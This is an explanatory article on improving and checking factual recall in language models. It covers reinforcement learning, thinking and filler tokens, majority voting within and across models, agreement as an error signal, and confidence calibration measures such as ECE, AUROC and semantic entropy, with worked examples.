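| TriviaQA | 63.54 → 69.89 | 54.86 → 65.85 | 49.39 → 59.94 |
| Natural Questions | 30.15 → 46.39 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.42 → 34.12 |
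| PopQA | 23.52 → 31.44 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 16.96 → 22.27 |
| SimpleQA | 5.43 → 4.74 | 3.56 → 4.33 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

Larger models also improved. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters went from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions. Training also worked better than majority voting and step-by-step prompting, which Yang and colleagues tried on the models before this training.

Some of the measured gain may come from the way the models phrased their answers. Yang and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human annotators on 200 answers. The judge's only errors were rejecting answers that the humans accepted. It agreed with the humans on 89% of the answers from before training and 95% of those from afterwards. If these answers are typical, the judge wrongly rejected more answers from before training, and about 6 points of the gain could come from answers becoming easier to grade.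 The estimate is rough because the sample is small.

Phrasing is unlikely to explain all of Llama's 16-point gain on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference answers and so should teach it their style. Llama then scored 29.45%, slightly less than before the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also improved results when they trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on another, except where SimpleQA was involved.

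### Which facts training recovers

To find out which errors training corrected, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained model. They then looked at the questions that its greedy answer had got wrong. On Natural Questions, the trained models' greedy answers corrected the following shares:

| Right answers among 128 earlier samples | Share corrected by training |
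|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Training mostly helped with questions that the model could already answer some of the time. Of the right answers that had appeared in about a tenth of the samples, half became the model's greedy answer after training, even though it had not trained on those facts. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain such a high rate.

The questions with no right answer in 128 samples are harder to interpret. A model that answers a question correctly 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of giving no right answer in 128 samples. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a score of zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Training corrected the answers to 6–13% of these questions. These corrections probably include both facts that the model produced very rarely before training and some new lucky guesses.

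The pass@k results support the same conclusion. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two samples as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed with more samples, and at 256 the trained and untrained models scored nearly the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly turned unlikely right answers into the most likely ones, rather than adding facts to the model.

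This conclusion fits how the models were trained, but a right answer among 256 samples is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact. A model that guesses evenly among 200 capital cities has a 72% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k at large *k* therefore overstates what models know about questions with few possible answers.

The method stops working on SimpleQA, where the untrained models got only about 4% to 5% of the questions right. When every answer to a training question is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The experiment can't show whether these small models lack the facts or have stored them but produce them too rarely to earn a reward.

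Difficult questions were still useful for training when the model occasionally got them right. Yang and colleagues grouped the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were right, then trained a separate model on an equal number of questions from each group. Training on questions with no right answers produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70% for questions with 3 to 64 right answers and 31% for those with 65 or more. During training, the model attempted the hardest questions many more times, and its few right answers became steadily more common.

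### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

Thinking can help a model recall a fact such as a bassist's name, although the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where the answer depends on intermediate steps. Models that had learned to think during training recovered 40–65% of the WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but did not know without thinking, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. One caption in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives 5–15% for facts that were not encoded, but GPT-5 mini recovered about 19% of them.

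The difference suggests that thinking mainly helps models find stored facts, but it is not conclusive. A fact counts as encoded but not known even if the model failed only one of the four questions, and the model needs less help with such a fact than with one where it failed every question.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. Models without special training for thinking benefited less. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give the right answer at least once, but also less consistent.

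In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues first tested whether thinking helped by breaking complicated questions into steps. About 10% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified are labeled as needing reasoning or several steps. Thinking did not help more on these questions than on the simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

They then tested whether the model needs the content of its reasoning. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model give its final answer. Compared with no thinking, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which also supplied the questions for *Inside-Out*.

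Filler text probably helps because a model performs a fixed number of calculation steps for each token. Extra tokens let it do more calculation before it answers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. Repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, so the gain didn't come merely from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

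Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the right year, 2018, although in its reasoning it only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't perform. It also answered 2018 with long filler text, but not with the single sentence.

The content of the reasoning helps too. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to collect the facts Flash had mentioned in its reasoning, and removed any statement that revealed the right answer or the answer Flash had chosen. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. Flash did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When they replaced the reasoning trace with these facts and left thinking on, Flash did as well on EntityQuestions as it had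 with its full reasoning, which was much longer.

For example, Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers supplied the list without the statement about the tenth king. When they supplied filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to how thinking of one thing helps people remember related things.

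They attribute most of the gain from thinking to these related facts, but filler may account for more of it when a user asks only once. In another analysis, the same model averaged 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions when it used its own reasoning. If these figures are comparable with those for filler, filler produced more than three quarters of the improvement in single answers. Related facts would then matter more when the model has many attempts to reach the right answer.

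### When thinking adds errors

A model can also generate false claims while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues checked each claim in the reasoning traces with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked claims were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

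Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, the difference was smaller but still present. Even then, the false facts may not cause the wrong answer, because an earlier mistake, such as starting with the wrong person, could lead to both.

Filtering the traces could improve the answers somewhat. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues kept only the traces that mentioned facts, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2%. Keeping only traces whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3%. The second filter requires a way to check the facts, and a system that can search the web for them could usually search for the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training, which would not require a search when the model answers.

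Longer thinking doesn't reliably improve recall further. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models and reports that more thinking time didn't consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers. GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it thought for longer. In some cases, models made up details that supported their prior beliefs and became overconfident.

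These results are compatible with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*, because turning thinking on is different from making a model that already thinks continue for longer. The benefit of filler also peaked and then declined. Longer thinking can also make a model attempt more questions. Suppose it attempts 60% of the questions and gets half of those wrong, so it answers 30% of all questions correctly and 30% incorrectly. If longer thinking makes it attempt 80% and get 45% of those wrong, correct answers rise to 44% of all questions, but incorrect answers also rise, to 36%.

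## Does asking many times and taking the commonest answer help?

Majority voting is much more accurate than a single random sample. But on recall questions, it is only slightly more accurate than a greedy answer, which takes one request instead of dozens. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right.

### How voting works

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, has three steps:

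1. Ask the model the same question *n* times, starting afresh each time, at a temperature above zero.
2. Merge the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin".
3. Return the most frequent answer.

Majority voting picks the most common answer, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. An answer with 12 votes out of 32 wins if no other answer has more than 11.

Poor merging of answers can change which one wins. A right answer worded several ways can split its votes and lose to a less common wrong answer that is always worded the same way. Yang and colleagues asked models for a single name in as few words as possible to limit variation in wording, and compared the answers as normalized text. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, merged two answers if a language model judged that each implied the other. For answers that are hard to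 group, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) mainly uses a variant that prompts a model to choose among the answers instead of counting them.

### Why voting helps with arithmetic

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems that models solve step by step. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single greedy solution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, taking the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

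Their explanation is that the different correct ways to solve a problem all lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy solution left out the second stop and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different calculations.

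Voting can beat greedy decoding here because it adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning traces that lead to an answer:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*),

where the sum covers every possible trace *r*. Greedy decoding follows only one trace. If that trace leads to 40 but the traces leading to 25 have a total probability of 0.6, greedy decoding fails and the vote succeeds.

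A model that answers directly has no reasoning traces whose probabilities add up, so its greedy answer is usually also its most probable one. Another result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. Voting raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 27.7% when the model wrote its solutions in full sentences, but from 5.0% to 6.5% when it wrote only equations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shorter solutions left less room for variety.

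### What happens as the number of votes grows

As the number of samples increases, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model assigns it. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, and is right only if that answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers two questions. On one, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and ten wrong answers have 0.06 each. On the other, the right answer has 0.3, one popular wrong answer has 0.5, and many rare answers share the remaining 0.2. With ties broken at random, the vote is right about this often:

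| Samples | Scattered errors | One popular error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% | 53% |
| 32 | 99% | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The right answer gets less than half of the votes on each question. It still wins on the question with scattered errors, because no single wrong answer gets many votes, but it loses on the question with a popular error. Adding votes can lower the average score, which peaks and then settles at 50%, because the vote becomes reliably right on the question with scattered errors sooner than it becomes reliably wrong on the other.

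If a single sample is correct with probability *p*, unlimited voting raises accuracy from *p* to 1 on a question where the right answer is the most probable, and lowers it from *p* to 0 where a wrong answer is. In the example, accuracy rises by 60 points on one question and falls by 30 on the other. The loss is always less than 50 points, because the right answer has a probability below 0.5 when another answer is more probable.

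*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes many such losses. When small models answered hard science problems, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of them. The average score may not have fallen, since a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. The paper also tests whether a few samples can predict which problems will benefit from voting. Neither agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens was a useful guide.

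Having many plausible answers makes a single sample less likely to be right, but it can help the vote if the errors are spread among them. With ten equally popular wrong answers, the right answer wins, given enough samples, if its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. With only one wrong answer, it needs more than 50%. If most of the samples share a misconception, the vote gives the wrong answer however many other answers are possible.

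### Tests on factual questions

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared voting over their 1,000 samples per question with other methods. The results, in percent:

| Model | One random sample | Greedy answer | Majority vote | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4 | 22.1 | 23.7 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.3 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 49.8 |
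| Average | 13.3 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 44.3 |

On average, voting was 8.7 points more accurate than a random sample but only 0.8 points more accurate than greedy decoding. For Gemma, voting was no better than greedy decoding. Someone who uses a chatbot at its normal temperature could gain a lot by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, but a developer who can set the temperature to zero would get nearly the same improvement from one request.

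Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Taking the most common of 32 direct answers was only marginally more accurate than using a greedy answer. Sampling 8, 16 or 64 answers instead made no meaningful difference. By comparison, the reinforcement learning described earlier raised accuracy by about 10 points on average.

They explain that the vote approximates the most probable answer, so it can't select a right answer that has a low probability. This explains most of the failures, but probably not all. On some questions that the greedy answer got wrong, at least 65 of 128 samples were right. A vote would have corrected those if it had counted different wordings of the same answer together. Such cases must have been too rare to raise the overall score by much.

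Voting improved accuracy more when the model reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. Wang and colleagues tested voting with reasoning on two sets of closed-book questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require connecting two facts, PaLM gave an exactly matching answer 27.1% of the time without reasoning, 28.9% with one greedy reasoning trace and 33.8% with voting over many traces. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 71.3%, 74.2% and 78.4%. These results are from 2022 and cover one model that had no special training in reasoning.

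It is unclear how much voting helps current reasoning models on one-step facts. Yang and colleagues tested voting and step-by-step reasoning only separately. If reasoning makes the answers more consistent, as Calderon and colleagues found for models trained to think, voting has less disagreement to resolve. If it makes them more varied, as it did for Gemma 3, voting could help more.

### Finding the right answer and choosing it

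A right answer among the samples is useful only if some method can select it. Pass@1000, the share of questions for which at least one of 1,000 samples is right, averages 44.3% (last column of the table above), twice the accuracy of the vote. The vote therefore returned a wrong answer on about half of the questions that the model answered correctly at least once.

The two measures can differ even more. For the two questions in the worked example, pass@10 averages 98%, while a vote over ten samples is right 53% of the time. Taking more samples raises pass@k towards 100% on both questions, but makes the vote less accurate on the question with a common wrong answer.

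The 44.3% in *Inside-Out* may also include some luck. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the right answers in their samples were guesses.

Another way to choose is to score each candidate answer and return the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a second language model, the same model asked whether the answer is true, or a classifier trained on the model's internal state. This method can select an answer that appeared only once, which would almost never win a vote.

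Scoring answers improves on voting only if the score contains information that the vote lacks. The model's own probability for each answer adds little, because the frequency of an answer already estimates it. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3% accuracy, compared with 22.0% for voting. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the length-adjusted probability of each solution, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

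Picking the right answer by its score also becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each wrong answer has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. The right answer then comes first about 90% of the time against ten wrong answers, but only about 37% against 100. This may help explain why the classifier in *Inside-Out* was much better at ranking pairs of answers than at picking one answer from 1,000 samples.

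A weighted vote multiplies the number of times each answer appears by a score for that answer. Suppose ten samples include the right answer three times and a popular wrong answer five times. A plain vote picks the wrong answer. If a scorer gives the right answer 0.8 and the wrong one 0.4, the weighted totals are 2.4 and 2.0, and the right answer wins. But if the wrong answer gets 0.6, its total is 3.0 and it wins again. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* reports notable improvements over plain voting from weighting the votes by a separate score, with the largest improvement for a Llama model.

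### Voting across different models

If a model repeats the same mistake, a different model might not share it, so one could ask several models and take the most common answer. This works well if their errors are independent. With fifteen such models, each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. If they all gave the same wrong answers to the same questions, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

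*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate on a multiple-choice test, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may not be the only reason the vote fell short, because an equal vote also gives weaker models as much influence as the best one.

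At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Luck could produce a similar figure, though the study presents it as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time. The models tested clearly did much better than guessing, but the 98.4% does not show how much they knew.

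*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common between more accurate models. A vote among the best models may therefore improve accuracy less than one would expect from their individual scores. Models from the same family often shared errors, but so did some with no publicly known connection. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

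The rate of shared errors depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every pair of answers in which at least one is wrong, and measures how often both are wrong in the same way. Suppose two models are each wrong half the time, independently, and give the same wrong answer to a third of the questions they both get wrong. The rate is 33% by the first definition and 11% by the second.

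On open questions, where models write their own answers, shared errors may be much rarer. Tan and colleagues looked at questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This doesn't contradict the 87% from the Colombian test, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, so even models that err at random will often agree. The 87% also covers only models that answered wrongly, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama answered correctly or inconsistently.

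Voting across models might therefore help more with names and dates than it did with Colombian law, but the 9.6% figure does not come from a test of voting. Results on reasoning problems are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that combining several models worked much worse than sampling one model repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models can select answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Its analysis predicts that the benefit depends mainly on how independent the models' errors are.

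### Agreement as a warning sign

Even when voting doesn't improve the answer, disagreement among the samples can show that the answer is unreliable. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* to find errors in long answers. A model is likely to call Lionel Messi a footballer every time, but if it has little information about a John Smith, it may give him a different profession in each sample.

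They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Then they sampled 20 more articles on each subject. For each original sentence, they asked ChatGPT whether each new article supported it. A "yes" counted as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's warning score was the average.

Manakul and colleagues tested the scores by ranking the sentences from most to least suspicious and measuring how many near the top were inaccurate. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve was 93.4 out of 100. A random ranking would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained errors, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 87.5. Repeated sampling therefore identified errors better than the model's probabilities did. For ranking whole articles, four samples worked nearly as well as 20.

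Newer tests show that agreement among sampled answers can be a weak sign that they are correct. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analyzed samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant sampled 50 answers per question.

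On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, it reached 80% agreement in 59% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in only 28% of them. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

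Agreement among samples predicted whether the most common answer was right better on AIME than on GPQA. For GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step prompting, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.26 to 0.35 on GPQA. One likely reason is that wrong answers can scatter across 1,000 numbers on AIME but only four options on GPQA. Some of the agreement on GPQA came from a bias toward options in certain positions. Like AIME problems, questions about names and dates have many possible answers, so agreement may be more useful for them than the GPQA results suggest. But AIME tests mathematical reasoning, and GPT-4.1 is from April 2025, so these results don't measure how well agreement predicts correct recall in current models.

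Ding also found that the two smaller GPT-4.1 models and their Claude counterparts chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Agreement between models from different companies can therefore also be misleading, although this part of the study was exploratory.

### Errors that repeat every time

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model always repeats, and it can mislead even when the model repeats the error only most of the time. On the question about the Volvo B58, about 15 of 20 samples from Gemma would be "BMW", so a user who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust a wrong answer.

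Tan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which 15 samples and the greedy answer all give the same wrong answer. They tested a detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For four models on TriviaQA and SciQ, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that were always the same.

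This drop follows largely from how these errors are defined. If all the samples agree, the detector has no disagreement to measure, so it can't rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. How common these errors are matters more. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes, which makes agreement less useful for finding mistakes.

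The sampling temperature affects how many errors count as repeated. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose a model chooses between two single-token answers, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. Fifteen samples would all be wrong only 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples are wrong 40% of the time. Some of the errors that seemed consistent would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

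A different model can provide information that more samples from the same model cannot. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's internal state to detect the model's repeated errors on SciQ, and it scored 0.825 on the same scale. Adding a second classifier, which used Llama 3.1 70B's internal state as it read Qwen's answers, raised the score to 0.879. The Llama classifier alone scored 0.874, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the larger model.

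## Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

A language model can tell to some extent which of its answers are wrong. Models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But when they state their confidence as a percentage, it tends to be too high, and they are as confident in some wrong answers as in any right one.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers half of the questions on a test correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But a user can't use that confidence to pick out the right answers, because it is the same for all of them. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination.

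The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting more:

ECE = Σ (*n*_g / *N*) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where *n*_g is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total.

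AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*q* − *c*)², where *q* is the confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

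Here are the three measures for a model that gets five out of ten answers right:

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the five right answers, 80% for the five wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 80% for five answers, four of them right; 20% for the other five, one of them right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The second row has the worst ECE and Brier score, but rejecting every answer with a confidence below 85% would remove all its errors and keep all its right answers. Although the first row has a perfect ECE, no confidence threshold could separate its errors from its right answers.

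A good ECE can also be a coincidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes a model that gave confidences of 85% to 100% on every test. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

### Where a confidence can come from

There are five common ways to obtain a confidence for a short answer:

| Source | How to compute it | Extra cost |
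|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiply or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | None, if the provider reveals them |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Show the model its answer and read off the probability it gives to "True" | One short request |
| Stated percentage | Ask for a percentage along with the answer | A few tokens |
| Answer frequency | Sample many answers and find the share that agree | Dozens of requests |
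| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how spread out they are | About ten requests, plus comparisons between answers |

Answer probability is the measure of confidence that takes the least compute, but it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, because each wording has its own probability. Multiplying token probabilities also penalizes long answers, so researchers often average them instead.

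Reasoning can also make a model's answer probabilities too high. Once the model has settled on an answer in its reasoning trace, it gives that answer a high probability when writing it out, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues found this in a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, where they supplied paragraphs that sometimes lacked the necessary information. The answer probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still ranked the answers fairly well. Their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the seven methods compared, though it fell to 0.60 on six other tests.

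### Asking the model to judge its answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters evaluate their own answers. They sampled an answer at temperature 1, then gave the model the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

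Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model gave right answers noticeably higher values than wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples with their correct verdicts fixed much of the miscalibration but had less effect on the AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the model how to use the scale more than how to recognize errors.

A model's own mistakes are especially hard for it to judge because it generated them as likely answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model.

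Self-evaluation improved on short answers when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled. In one example, the model is asked who the third US president was and must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct, given a list containing James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The model can see the alternatives and that Jefferson came up more than once, so some of the improvement may come from the same information that a vote among sampled answers uses. The gain was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

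Across five kinds of tasks, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But their models had gone through only the first stage of training, and they warn that the methods may work less well on chat assistants.

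### Predicting success before answering

They also trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target, so the prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", estimates how often the model answers that question correctly.

On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions it could mostly answer from the others with an AUROC of 0.864, and its predictions were well calibrated. This ability only partly carried over to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but 0.606 for supplying the last word of a passage. Training on passages as well raised the AUROC for last words to 0.853.

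A model could predict which questions it will get right by learning that questions about obscure people are hard, without knowing anything about itself. To test whether models also use information about their own knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size but with different training text, and compared their predictions on questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On those only B got right, B's was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but gaps of only about six points suggest that the predictions depended mostly on how hard a question is for any model.

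The predictions also changed when the prompt included new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%, although the model's training had included no such articles.

### Stated percentages

Chatbot users usually can't see token probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. Wei and colleagues did this with four OpenAI models on SimpleQA in 2024. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, and the larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than o1-mini and GPT-4o mini. But all four consistently overstated how often they were right.

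*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) reports the same for a similar test in Chinese. Every model was overconfident when it gave a confidence above 50, and calibration improved steadily with size across four Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the way OpenAI selected its questions. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its answers to 100 proposed questions and gets 80 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If annotators then discard half of the questions it got right as too easy, 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain. The model now looks overconfident, with 80% confidence and 67% accuracy, although it hasn't changed. The effect should be largest for GPT-4o, because the annotators selected SimpleQA questions using answers from other GPT-4 models.

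*From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tested models on questions about software development. Accuracy again rose with stated confidence, and every model was overconfident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which uses SimpleQA's confidence prompt, also finds that models from different families consistently give wrong answers high confidence. When a model declines to answer, its confidence is nearly always close to zero, so the number adds little information beyond the refusal itself.

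High confidence in wrong answers would do less harm if right answers received even higher confidence, as in the second row of the first table. In small models, the difference is slight. Damani and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, to state its confidence as a percentage on six tests that included TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The average AUROC was 0.59, which means that a wrong answer would receive higher confidence than a right one in roughly four comparisons out of ten. The leading models of 2026 probably do better because they are much larger, and calibration improved with size in the 2024 results.

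### How often an answer comes up

Wei and colleagues also asked each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1 and measured the model's confidence by how often its most common answer appeared. For all four models, more frequent answers were right more often. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so repeated sampling was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence percentages the model stated.

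The answers were grouped by matching text, so a correct answer worded in several ways would seem less frequent than it was. This could hide some overconfidence.

How often GPT-4.1 gave an answer was a poorer guide to whether it was correct on the difficult science questions described earlier. But those questions had four options each, while SimpleQA's are open-ended, so the difference does not show that calibration worsened between the two models.

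### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes semantic entropy, a method whose main idea is to group answers by meaning instead of by text. It is meant to detect arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

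The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgment with the question in view, so that "Paris" can mean the same as "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If *n*_c of the *M* answers fall into group *c*, the simplest version of the entropy is

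SE = −Σ (*n*_c / *M*) × ln(*n*_c / *M*).

The entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but the unweighted version worked about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

One of the test questions asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Suppose the ten answers are "1 October 1998" four times, "October 1, 1998" twice, "1998" three times and "1999" once. The first answer starts a group. "October 1, 1998" implies it and follows from it, so it joins. "1998" follows from the full date but does not imply it, so it starts a second group, and "1999" starts a third. The groups have six, three and one answers, and the entropy is

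−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

The result depends heavily on the grouping:

| Rule for grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Each answer implies the other | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
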